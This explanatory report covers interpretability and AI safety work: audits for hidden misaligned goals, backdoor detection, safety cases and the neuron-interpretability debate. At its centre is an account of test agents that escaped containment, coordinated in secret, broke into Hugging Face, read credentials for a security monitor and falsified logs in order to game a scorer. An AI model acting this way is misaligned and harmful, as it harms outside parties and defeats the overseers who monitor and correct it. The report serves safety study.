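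Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks studying Claude Opus 4.6. Besides the work on evaluation awareness, they compared versions of the model from different stages of training and inspected the autoencoder features that had changed most. They found nothing particularly worrying. For example, features for factual accuracy became more active in tests of honesty, as the developers had intended. The same comparison in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large rise in features for evaluation awareness.

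Anthropic thinks an investigation of this kind would probably, though not certainly, have found a misaligned goal that was active in many situations. It does not expect the investigation to find misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers did not study, and behavioural tests have the same gap. The steering experiments gave more direct support, because Anthropic ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated. If the model had behaved well only because it recognised tests, its behaviour should have differed much more between the two conditions than it did, provided that the suppression worked.

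Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives a similar account for Mythos Preview. The company was "further reassured" by the limited white-box work on earlier models. It gave less weight than before to the argument from continuity, because capability had increased more than it did between previous releases.

### Is imperfect evidence worth having?

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The blind spots of autoencoders, lenses and probes are good reasons to agree with him. To show that a model has no deceptive aim, researchers would have to rule out every way it might represent one.

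The usual reply is that no other method is reliable either, and that imperfect evidence still helps if it is independent. Suppose that 1% of models have a dangerous hidden aim, and that a behavioural audit catches 70% of these and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 0.3% chance of having such an aim. If it also passes an internal audit that catches 70% and makes independent errors, the chance falls to about 0.09%. But if the second audit misses exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at about 0.3%.

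The reply is sound but incomplete, because it is hard to establish that the evidence is independent. Internal readings come from the same test scenarios as the behavioural results, so both miss any aim that those scenarios do not bring out. Anthropic's verbalizer is an earlier version of the model it describes, and Claude models grade many of the transcripts. Anthropic considers it unlikely that these models would cooperate to hide a problem, but they might still share blind spots.

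The reply also answers a more modest question than Nanda's. A reading that catches some deceptive models is useful, especially when the developer can then confirm the problem it reveals. But a clean result from such a reading does not justify giving a powerful model much more freedom.

### The missing ground truth

Nobody knows the real value of the 70% detection rate assumed in this example. Researchers can measure how often an audit finds objectives they planted, but they have no collection of frontier models known to have developed deceptive aims on their own. If the internal audit caught only 20% of naturally deceptive models, a clean result from it alone would reduce the probability of deception only from 1% to 0.8%.

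A planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one, because researchers usually plant it by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a distinct trace. In *AuditBench*, the same behaviours were much easier to find in models that had learned them from documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations. The auditor succeeded on 86.6% of its attempts with the document-trained models when it had the best tool and the models had received the weaker training against confession. A success rate therefore depends as much on how the researchers made the model as on the audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about such exercises in general, and says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit would carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

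Misalignment that arises naturally may also take a different form. When Anthropic's researchers let misalignment develop more realistically, by having models learn to cheat in training, the models developed a general tendency to misbehave that varied between settings. Anthropic contrasts this with a consistent misaligned goal. An investigator who searches such a model for a single secret objective might find nothing, even though the model behaves badly. Similarly, Anthropic is fairly confident that the reckless acts of early versions of Mythos Preview were attempts to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and served no separate hidden purpose.

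Findings from weaker models also may not apply to more capable ones. Anthropic's own exercises used models with planted objectives, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company assessed Opus 4.6, it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or its most capable models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the gap in ability significantly limits its confidence that findings from deliberately misaligned Sonnet 4 models apply. A more capable model might hide an aim better, or represent it in a way the tools have not been tested on. Researchers could reduce this doubt by planting objectives in current frontier models through ordinary training, then giving the models to auditors who do not know which ones have been altered.

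## How do interpretability and security work depend on each other?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had deliberately given the agents a harmful goal, and they got past the containment meant to keep them out of outside systems. To explain the break-in, investigators had to examine both what the models were trying to do and what the computer systems around them allowed.

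### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

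The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed an automated scorer would check whether they had used the permitted method, and they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include this check.

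OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July.

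Several protections were missing. OpenAI runs such evaluations without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. The agents also lacked the system prompts OpenAI uses to instruct its commercial agents to stay within bounds. Nor did they have the auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions before the software executes them. OpenAI did monitor chains of thought, but this monitoring focused on its staff's use of coding agents and did not cover all research runs.

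### Did anyone read the activations?

The published explanations are based on text. OpenAI searched the chains of thought, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. Wijk and colleagues list the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought as their main sources. They could not have recorded activations from the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers could not use the model either.

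The agents often wrote openly about cheating, but it was less clear from their text which motive mattered most. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

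An experiment on the model's internals might have settled the question. If suppressing the representation of the scorer had stopped the model from joining the attack, but suppressing the representation of a stored solution had not, researchers would have had causal evidence for the second account. They could not run this experiment while they had no access to the model.

Text records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two accounts may concern different runs or different logs. The agents did not seem inclined to falsify their chains of thought. Activations could be a further check if the developer records them on machines that the agents cannot reach.

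OpenAI has since added readings of the model's internal activity to its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers first inspect this activity at every token the model generates. They pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

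Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. Since activation probes use very little computation, the later stages presumably account for most of this. The post gives no error rates. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after learning what to look for and does not separate how much the activations and the text each contributed.

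An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. According to the timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. If staff had received notice within 30 minutes and then followed the new rule, they would have paused the run by about 13:03.

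### A failure of security or of alignment?

Many security practitioners regard the incident as a failure of basic containment. OpenAI gave agents with strong hacking skills access to shared services, issued the same credentials to many runs, and resumed testing two days after discovering an intrusion. In their view, the agents' motives hardly matter, because a secure environment should contain any program, even a malicious one. Standard practice is to limit permissions, separate machines and check identities. These measures might not have stopped every step, because some of the weaknesses the agents exploited were previously unknown, but they should have limited how far the agents could get by exploiting one.

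On the alignment reading, the agents should not have tried to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified vulnerability. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began still joined it. At least one agent refused because it judged another agent's actions malicious. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". If agents keep looking for ways around their instructions as they become more capable, developers will have to find every serious weakness before the agents do.

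OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Models had earned rewards for exploring their environment and using tools they were not meant to have, and the rate of such exploration rose during a training run that contributed to the main model. That model had also trained while an earlier unintended message board and internet access were available. Training had reinforced improvised communication, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. The model had thus learned in an environment with a containment gap, so better security during training might also have produced a better-behaved model.

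Some people try to combine the two readings. They think that known control measures would have prevented the breach and that OpenAI was responsible for using them, but they do not consider the security of AI agents a solved problem, since measures that contain today's agents may fail against better ones. They want more research on control, tools that make existing methods easier to use, and organisational changes to ensure that companies use them. They expect more spending on control to achieve more than more spending on alignment. Neither control nor alignment would stop a criminal who uses a model for an attack, so they also want stronger defences for the software that everyone depends on.

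The ignored alerts support the demand for organisational change. The preference for spending on control is harder to justify, because the risk depends on both containment and alignment. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, 5% of them try to escape, and each of those 500 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one escape is then about 39%. If stronger containment made each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, the chance would fall to about 5%. If better alignment instead made attempts a hundred times rarer, it would fall to about 0.5%. These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, but the July agents shared their discoveries, so a single success could help hundreds of others.

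A hundredfold reduction may not even require new training. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its production system prompt and agent software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100 in preliminary experiments. The table separates OpenAI's own findings from inferences about what each protection could have changed:

| Protection | What it could have changed | Basis |
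|---|---|---|
| Containment | The agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they intended | Inference; assumes that no other route was open |
| Guardrails | Classifiers would have flagged the agents' outputs, and auto-review would have flagged most of their dangerous actions | OpenAI's tests after the incident |
| Monitoring of text | The security team would have received an alert more than a day before the breach | OpenAI's estimate; that staff would then have stopped the run is inference |
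| Monitoring of activations | Staff might have noticed runs in which the text looked harmless, and researchers could have tested explanations of the agents' motives | Inference |
| Better training | Fewer agents would have tried to cheat, and more would have refused to join the attack | Inference from the behaviour that training had rewarded |

Wijk and colleagues did not assess how effective the safeguards were, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. They think the cyber classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions. But a developer that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability cannot let classifiers block the hacking. The developer can still use monitoring, because it need not affect a run until somebody decides to stop it.

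### Safeguards that do not protect a stolen copy

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the filters, monitors and user checks on the developer's servers. The copy would also lack most interpretability-based safeguards, because activation probes and steering vectors are not part of the weights. The effects of the internal penalties that Fel and colleagues used in training would remain, at least until the thief retrained the model. Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people remove its safeguards.

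Better monitoring therefore makes it more important to secure the weights. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier on the server blocks 95% of the rest, so that only 0.5% succeed. On a stolen copy without the classifier, 10% succeed, 20 times as many, even before the thief retrains the model.

The July incident suggests that developers must guard against theft of the weights by the models they are running, as well as by the outsiders and dishonest employees they usually have in mind. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI afterwards moved the affected model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys.

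Researchers can rely on an internal reading only if they can also trust the machine that recorded it, so an activation monitor needs the same protection. The monitor consists of software, stored thresholds and an alarm channel, and an agent that controls the underlying machines might be able to interfere with any of them. The agents' access to credentials for OpenAI's security tool shows that this concern is realistic, although having credentials is not the same as disabling the tool.

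### Access for outside researchers

Mechanistic research requires access to a model's activations and usually the ability to change them, while good weight security lets few people access the weights. Each organisation that holds a copy of the weights is another possible target for theft. METR reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Much more would be at risk if an evaluator stored the weights of a frontier model.

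The July investigation is an example of limited access. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them data and answered their questions. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to analyse the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, and accepted no other payment. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report, but they could say whether they considered the removals important.

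These terms protected OpenAI's secrets but left the company in control of the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, which substantially improved their understanding of the incident. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wants a neutral investigator to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

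Interpretability researchers mainly lacked access to the model. OpenAI could perhaps have provided it without giving the model another opportunity to attack anything. A researcher can recover the activations from a saved transcript by running the text through the model again, without tools or a network connection. Fel and colleagues tested their probes this way on recorded attempts. Researchers could also alter the activations just before an agent decided to join the attack and see whether its next words changed. The experiment could run on an isolated machine, as long as no software executed those words as commands.

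Developers could offer similar access remotely, through a hardened interface like the one Google DeepMind's safety plan proposes for engineers. The interface would run experiments on the developer's machines and return the results. Its designers would have to decide how much data may leave those machines.

A limit on outgoing data that prevents someone from copying a model's weights can also prevent a researcher from exporting its activations, because activations can take up as much space as the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, so the weights take up 2 terabytes. If it has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, one token produces a million activations, or 2 megabytes at the same precision. A million tokens therefore produce 2 terabytes of activations.

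The solution is to run the analysis where the data is stored. A researcher could train a linear probe on the developer's machines and export only its 10,001 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. This works less well for exploratory research, where researchers don't yet know what to measure. Researchers who can see exact internal values for any input they choose could also gradually learn about the weights, so the developer would have to restrict or review some experiments.

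Open-weight models avoid the conflict because anyone can examine and alter them. They are the best place to develop methods and check published claims. But researchers can't learn what happened inside a closed model by studying an open one, so outside researchers still need some access to the closed model to investigate an incident like the one in July.

### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker might add poisoned examples to a dataset or alter a finished model before other people download it. Security staff can investigate who was able to change the data or the weights, and interpretability researchers can look for traces of the change.

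In the July incident, one agent found 14 user credentials that gave it write access to Hugging Face, a platform that distributes models and datasets. The agents were looking for help with their benchmark, but an intruder with other aims could use such access to tamper with files that many developers download.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵ (about 3 × 10²³) possibilities. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10 million years. Testers also need to recognise the bad behaviour, which is difficult if the backdoor only makes the code the model writes slightly less secure.

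Researchers therefore look for signs of the backdoor inside the model. In weight analysis, they train a classifier on many clean and many compromised models and use it to judge new ones. In trigger inversion, they try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image model f and a suspected target label t, they look for the change δ that minimises

average over ordinary images x of loss(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

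The first term is small when adding δ makes the model answer t, and the second penalises large changes. If most labels require changing a hundred pixels and one requires changing only six, that label is suspicious. This doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a clean model may also have learned a shortcut that a small change can exploit. Language models are harder to examine this way because their inputs are separate tokens and a backdoor can affect a long answer or a series of actions instead of a single label.

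IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. Research teams worked on both approaches and tested their software on clean models and models with planted backdoors. Such tests can measure error rates for the kinds of backdoor the organisers include but, as with alignment audits of planted objectives, it is uncertain how well the results apply to kinds they did not think of.

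Good security records can make the search easier. If a developer knows which day somebody altered a dataset, researchers can compare versions of the model from before and after it was trained on that data. Anthropic already compares internal features between stages of training when it looks for misalignment. Without reliable records, researchers may not know which versions to compare, or whether the earlier one is clean.

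### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For frontier models, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned aims.

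In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model. Its developer can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that the model could deliberately do badly on capability tests or undermine monitoring. Good test results alone would then be weak evidence of safety.

OpenAI's August 2026 post names three safeguards that could form the main parts of a safety case, although the post does not present them as one. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring lets staff detect and respond to them, and security limits what the model can reach. Interpretability could support the alignment part with evidence about the model's aims and the monitoring part with activation readings. Evidence for the security part would come from having skilled attackers try to break the containment.

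Suppose the developer shows that a model attempts something dangerous in 1% of runs, that monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and that containment fails against 10% of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous attempt gets through in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of runs. If a single fault also makes all three safeguards fail together in 0.1% of runs, the total rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Strengthening any one safeguard in the remaining runs would barely change this figure, because the shared fault accounts for most of it.

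In the July incident, seemingly separate safeguards shared several weaknesses. The cyber classifiers, the protective system prompt and auto-review were all missing because OpenAI was using a research setup instead of its production setup. Different alarms also depended on people making the right decision. On 27 June, the tool worked and the responders identified the source, but the run continued.

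Adding activation readings to text monitoring helps less if both monitors were trained on the same misleading examples, run on a machine that the agent can compromise, or send their alarms to a team that does not respond. An AI monitor might also share a weakness with the model it watches. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them in its analysis, since it had cooperated with other agents in the attack.

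A safety case should therefore include tests of the safeguards in combination. A developer could stage a harmless violation with one safeguard disabled and see whether the others stop the violation, including whether staff respond in time. It could also give a testing team control of one machine and count how many safeguards fail. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test the security of its research environments continuously. Continuous testing is useful because a safety case can become outdated whenever somebody changes a permission or connects a new service.

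The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safety case written for a public launch would not have covered it. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. A safety case for such a model would have to be ready before its first run with tools, when the developer knows least about how it behaves.

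## Is understanding keeping pace with capability?

Developers replace their frontier models every few months, and researchers have to study each new one afresh. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They see a risk that the gap will widen as models grow. Models may reason in ways that nobody can trace, deception may go unnoticed, and safety guarantees may fail because they rest on incomplete understanding. To find out whether the gap is widening, researchers would have to measure both what models can do and how well people understand them.

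### How to measure the gap

Researchers already measure capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Newer models followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

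Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also published figures on how its models' pretraining perplexity has improved, and has proposed using them to pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Researchers have no established measure of how well they understand AI models. The number of features found is a poor substitute. A larger sparse autoencoder can split one feature into several, which raises the count without adding knowledge, and nobody knows how many features there are in total. The labels given to features may also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers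 had labelled "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. The number of papers published is an even worse measure of understanding because it reflects how much researchers write.

Four other quantities come closer to what safety work needs:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviour explained | Replace part of the model with the explanation's predictions and see how much performance remains | A good average can hide rare behaviour |
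| Success at predicting unseen behaviour | Write down what the model will do under new conditions, then run it | Easy predictions inflate the score |
| Problems found before release | Divide the problems found through internal readings by all the problems that exist | Nobody knows how many remain undiscovered |
| Hours per explanation | Divide the working time by the number of explanations that pass a test | Researchers can choose easy cases |

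The first can use the model's loss, its average error at predicting the next token:

share explained = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation in its place) / (loss with the part removed − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, removing a component raises it to 2.5, and substituting the explanation's predictions brings it down to 2.1, the explanation accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 increase, or 80%.

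Predictions based on a model's internals need to be compared with predictions made without them. If people who have studied the internals correctly predict the model's behaviour in 80% of new situations, and people who have only read its past answers manage 75%, studying the internals has added five percentage points.

For the third measure, researchers can estimate the total number of problems by comparing two audits. Suppose a behavioural audit finds 20 problems, an internal audit finds 10, and 8 are found by both. The internal audit found 8 of the behavioural audit's 20 problems, so if the audits are independent, it probably finds about 40% of all problems, and the total is about 25. If both audits tend to find the same obvious problems, the real total is higher and the internal audit's share is lower. A developer could calculate this from its own records if they show which method found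 each problem.

### Reasons to expect a wider gap

Models now work on tasks much longer than anything researchers have traced. An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. If an agent wrote 100,000 tokens in a run and each graph took an hour to analyse, analysing the whole run would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Researchers would analyse only the decisive tokens, but they would first have to find them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also influenced one another through tens of thousands of messages, so the cause of one agent's choice might lie in another agent's run.

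There is a lot of work to do even without agents. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand. He expected a model to contain millions that interact in complex ways. Anthropic was working on automating the search.

Changes in model design can make interpretability tools obsolete. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A method developed for one large MLP per layer may need changes to work on such a model. Replacing the transformer would be more disruptive, and Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

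Some of the computation may also never be explainable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field, as saying that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". For closed models, which include the most capable ones, outsiders have to trust the developer's claims or get special access.

### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

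The best-known argument that the gap may narrow is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which appeared on 15 October 2026. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and formerly studied neurons at OpenAI, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Under the superposition hypothesis, the concepts a neuron responds to need not be related, so researchers must untangle the network before they can study it. Cammarata thinks that concepts usually share a neuron because they are related, so researchers can study neurons directly.

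He calls the process recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends what it detects to something related, then extends that again. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Watching a neuron develop can reveal the connection between inputs that might look arbitrary in the finished neuron.

Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google introduced in 2014. A famous neuron in it responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he had helped present it as an example of one neuron representing unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability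 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the new last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixtures of unrelated things. The larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

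This is good evidence that a network does not have to be tangled, and that a new design can make models easier to read as well as harder. But the evidence applies only weakly to language models. An image classifier has to distinguish a limited set of objects, while a language model has to store an enormous number of facts, so sharing neurons among them is more useful.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

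As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what the researcher counts as one job and how weak an activation they include. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. He advises against treating the score as precise. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says it is highly speculative to suggest that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

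He also thinks the work gets easier as it proceeds. In excerpts quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*, he compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the answers around it can be. Larger models should help because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. If he is right, understanding a whole network could be easier than finding only the parts responsible for something vague, such as deception.

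### What the critics dispute

Comparing the two headline figures for how much of a model can be interpreted is misleading. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and his essay now gives 90% for Qwen3-32B. Zvi points out that this is not a like-for-like improvement. The figures come from different models, tools and standards, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles.

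A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata recently used modern AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The model had not changed since 2023, so the increase came from better tools or a more generous standard. Sampling error, about four percentage points either way, is far too small to explain it.

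Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too generous. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several neurons presented as having one meaning still seem to him to have several. The danger is that an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by *Media Monitor* (2026).

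Nanda's second objection would hold even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so a list of every neuron's meaning would leave nearly all the combinations unexamined. Cammarata's crossword comparison partly answers this, because researchers would study neurons together with their connections, but he has not yet shown that this scales to a frontier model's behaviour.

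The same *Media Monitor* summary reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B is about 9,000 times as high. The two estimates may be compatible, because Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable meaning, while Hilton estimates how much of the computation anyone can account for. A percentage of "understanding" therefore means little without a definition of what is being measured.

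Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Goodfire sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February. One observer whom Zvi quotes also noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was fine.

### The technical papers

A vague description can fit everything a neuron responds to, but it should be bad at predicting new responses. Prediction is therefore a better test than judging whether a list of examples has something in common. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay.

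They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but if tripling the training computation lowers the loss by 5%, then zeroing these activations raises the loss as much as training the model with only a little over half the computation.

They then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do combine unrelated meanings.

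AI agents investigated neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A separate model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It also estimated the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing a disabled neuron's strong activations with these estimates restored 73% of the recoverable performance. In the most demanding test, the agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard with a vague or mistaken description.

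Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are right 95% of the time for both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, they would correctly label 95 as active and wrongly label almost 5,000 as active. The simulation result is more informative, but errors could accumulate if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, as researchers did in Anthropic's replacement models.

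Eighteen days later came a challenge on the question of scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous group, measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and determined how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of ordinary models, which are not mixtures of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

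| Family | Weights, smallest to largest | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

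The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of weights, so larger models are simpler relative to their size. But explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model means accounting for 286,000 active neurons, 20 times as many as in the smallest. The absolute number matters more for whether understanding keeps pace with capability, unless the effort of explaining each neuron falls faster than the number of neurons rises.

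The group also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. One expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before the neurons process them. The group has not yet checked whether this holds in the model Goodfire used, and expects it may not. It plans to test the 90% claim next.

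*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's activations as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model with eight billion weights is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is part of both answers (John the Ripper and John the Evangelist), though the questions seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

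They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be read from the neurons, but a single neuron may not be enough. For example, the "John" neuron alone cannot show which John the model is representing.

Superposition has therefore lost some of its best-known evidence, but it has not been refuted. The new results concern MLP neurons, and mostly their strong activations. They do not yet explain how attention moves information between positions, or how 286,000 active neurons together produce one decision.

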